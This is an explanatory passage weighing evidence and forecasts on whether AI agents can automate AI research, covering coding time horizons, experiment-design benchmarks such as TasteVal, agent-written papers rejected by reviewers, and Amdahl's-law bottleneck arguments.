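The best results so far are in code. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, covers software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026 public models in a good harness had a time horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks. That is about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected only about four times.

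The agent writes a set of tests, then keeps changing its program until more of them pass. Mistakes show up as failed tests, so one bad decision rarely ruins the project. According to Greenblatt, easy checking helps in two ways, because developers can train models on these tasks and the agent can check its own work as it goes. Wei's verifier's law covers only the first advantage, but Greenblatt thinks the second is much larger.

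These long horizons are for a 50% success rate. For the end of 2026, Greenblatt forecast a horizon of years to decades at 50% but only hours or days at 90%. An AI company could accept such low reliability on long tasks for an internal tool it can test before using, but not for a training run it can afford only once.

Greenblatt also tried his own harness on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code was poor. He doesn't name the projects, so outsiders can't check his estimates.

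He got much less from an AI research task, which was to improve something people had already optimised well. The agents made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to just over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. This task was also easy to check, so the need for ideas seems to be a separate obstacle.

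Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports faster progress on a task with more room for improvement. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

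A job that first took an hour would take 20 minutes with Opus 4's changes and 69 seconds with Mythos Preview's. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and that real training wouldn't speed up by the same amount. Comparing the models is more informative than either speed-up alone, but these are Anthropic's own figures, and successive models differ in many ways, so we can't tell whether targeted training or general progress produced the gain.

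### Experiments with a fixed goal

Agents can also design experiments if somebody gives them a goal and a score. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as one trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

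Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tried to measure this ability separately from coding. The model under test proposes an experiment, and another agent, the same one in every run, writes the code and reports what happened. The model then proposes the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours on one processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and kept the best human attempt on each of eight tasks. They then calculated

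compute multiplier = (computing time the expert needed) / (computing time the model needed)

for reaching the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, which means that it needed about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert got in 40. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

Since December 2025 this multiplier has doubled about every three months for the best models. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The speed at which models match an expert's result has therefore improved much faster than their ability to go beyond it.

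The result is still evidence against the view that models can't exercise research judgement at all. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that were easy to check and gave quick feedback, and they supplied the research problem. Their results therefore cover choosing what to try in the settings that most resemble a contest.

### Research without a score to improve

Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on research tasks that had no score. They gave it the main question from each of two papers that were not yet public, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model's data have changed. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and processors for experiments. The original authors then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission.

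The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' early ideas. But the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use.

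AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults, and the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in any round. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable AI reviewer could serve as a verifier for reinforcement learning, which would make judging research much more like marking a contest. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would have looked just as reliable.

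A second attempt at the data question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, had most of the same faults. Two questions are still a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The study predates Opus 5.5, so the contrast with *TasteVal* could come from the newer model as well as from the lack of a score.

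Anthropic has tested a smaller kind of judgement, the choice of what to do next. It took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course in a session, gave models the session up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's own choice. It rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model as better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

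These were moments when the person had chosen badly. In another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. If a researcher chooses badly once in every ten decisions, the model's choice would be better in about

0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%

of all decisions. So the model could be useful as a second opinion without being ready to replace the researcher.

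OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work also show that agents need help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some interventions may have been trivial, and success rates rose during 2026. But the figure excludes failed tasks, so it probably understates how much help agents needed. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

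### Why AI research might come first

Many forecasters expect AI systems to automate AI research before most other work because it combines effort, data and fast feedback. The people who build the models do this work themselves, so they know what good performance looks like and can try a new model on their own tasks the same day. The work is also digital, so it avoids the problems with friction and grip that hold back robots.

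In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) put coding at the start of this process. They forecast when there would be a "superhuman coder", a system that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, with 30 times as many copies as the company has engineers. Their definition doesn't include coming up with ideas or setting priorities, but they still expected such a system to speed up AI progress substantially. Their overall median dates for its arrival were 2030 (Lifland) and 2028 (Jurkovic).

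Their model treats the lack of ready-made feedback as a gap that takes time to close. They start with a system that can complete long projects when given clear instructions and tests, and estimate how long developers would need to build one that needs only a vague description. At the 2024 rate of progress, Jurkovic's median was three months and Lifland's was six, while a group of professional forecasters said about 18. These are guesses, but they show how much the forecast depends on whether the lack of feedback is a brief inconvenience or a serious obstacle.

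Supporters also argue that research needs less brilliance than people think. Anthropic says ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Greenblatt similarly thinks much of today's progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgement would still speed up progress a lot. Early in 2026 he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

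He also gives dates for "parity", the point at which an organisation would rather lose all its human workers in a field than go back to the AI of 2020. His median is early 2031 for AI research and late 2034 for the wider group of activities that sustain AI and win wars, including mining, manufacturing and robotics. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra gives early 2030 for AI research and mid-2032 for a similar group that excludes warfare.

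Both forecasters therefore put AI research ahead of physical production, as Erdil's order of automation did in 2024. But these dates don't compare AI research with bookkeeping or customer service, so someone could accept them all and still expect AI to automate most office work before AI research.

### Why the least checkable part might hold up the rest

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect many ordinary jobs to be automated before researchers' jobs. This fits Erdil's earlier order, which put only the abstract reasoning in research near the front. He and Barnett argue that reasoning is just part of a researcher's job, which also includes managing long projects, coordinating with other people and operating complicated software and equipment. AI systems that can do all of that should also be able to do most routine jobs.

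Erdil and Barnett's detailed example is medical science. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks in an official American description of the job need abstract reasoning alone, and only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. This is weak evidence about AI research, which doesn't involve tissue samples or toxic materials. Their point about long projects applies better to AI research, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested lost track of their deadlines, budgets and instructions within six days.

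Erdil and Barnett also think automating ordinary work will matter more to the economy than automating research. They estimate that research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and that the country spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. If developers direct their effort to where the money is, they have good reason to put much of that effort into automating ordinary office work.

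The bottleneck argument doesn't require research to be unusually hard, only that one necessary part of it remains slow. Suppose that a project takes 100 hours, of which 40 go on code, 30 on running experiments, 15 on choosing what to try and 15 on judging the results. If AI makes part i of the work s_i times as fast, and that part originally took a share f_i of the time, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (f_1/s_1 + f_2/s_2 + f_3/s_3 + f_4/s_4)

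This is a version of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine.

| What AI speeds up | Hours left | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1 |
| Code, 50 times | 60.8 | 1.6 |
| Code, 50 times; experiments, twice | 45.8 | 2.2 |
| Code, 50 times; everything else, twice | 30.8 | 3.2 |
| Code and experiments take no time at all | 30 | 3.3 |

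A 50-fold improvement in coding, about the size of Anthropic's result, makes the whole project only 1.6 times as fast. Improving coding further could save less than one more hour, while doubling the speed of choosing and judging would save 15 hours if quality didn't drop. Anthropic already has a bottleneck of this kind, since its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

The example assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they can make up for a model's poor judgement by using its cheap labour to run more experiments. Suppose one in five of an expert's ideas succeeds, and one in 20 of a model's. The expert needs five experiments per success on average, and the model needs 20. If each experiment costs $10, the model's poorer judgement adds $150 to the cost of a success, which a company would pay to save an expert's time. If each experiment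 costs $1 million, the added cost is $15 million. Poor judgement is therefore a small obstacle for research on small models and a large one for research that needs full-scale training runs.

For the same reason, the supply of processors could limit progress even if AI did all the thinking. Erdil and Barnett note that computing power for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that software progress depends on experiments as well as ideas. If ideas and experiments were as hard to substitute for each other as labour and equipment are in American manufacturing, acceleration from software alone would stop before AI became ten times as efficient. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of how easily ideas can substitute for experiments in AI research.

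In the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), AI progress keeps accelerating without more people or computing power only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point compounds to a factor of about 2.4, and a 15% gain to a factor of about 4.

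They call this a rough calculation and think the return has been rising, so the calculation doesn't rule out such an acceleration soon. They list research taste, computing power and data among the possible bottlenecks. They also consider the possibility that AI systems will become very good at improving AI software without becoming much better at other valuable work. In that case, AI research could be automated early in a narrow sense, much as contest programming was, while most office jobs remained.

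Researchers could compare the two kinds of work more directly by giving both to the same model. Every few months, they could repeat the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues with new unpublished papers, and also give the model a month of a company's bookkeeping for the company's accountants to mark. If the model's work satisfied the accountants long before it satisfied the researchers, Erdil and Barnett would be right about the order, no matter how much the model could speed up training code.
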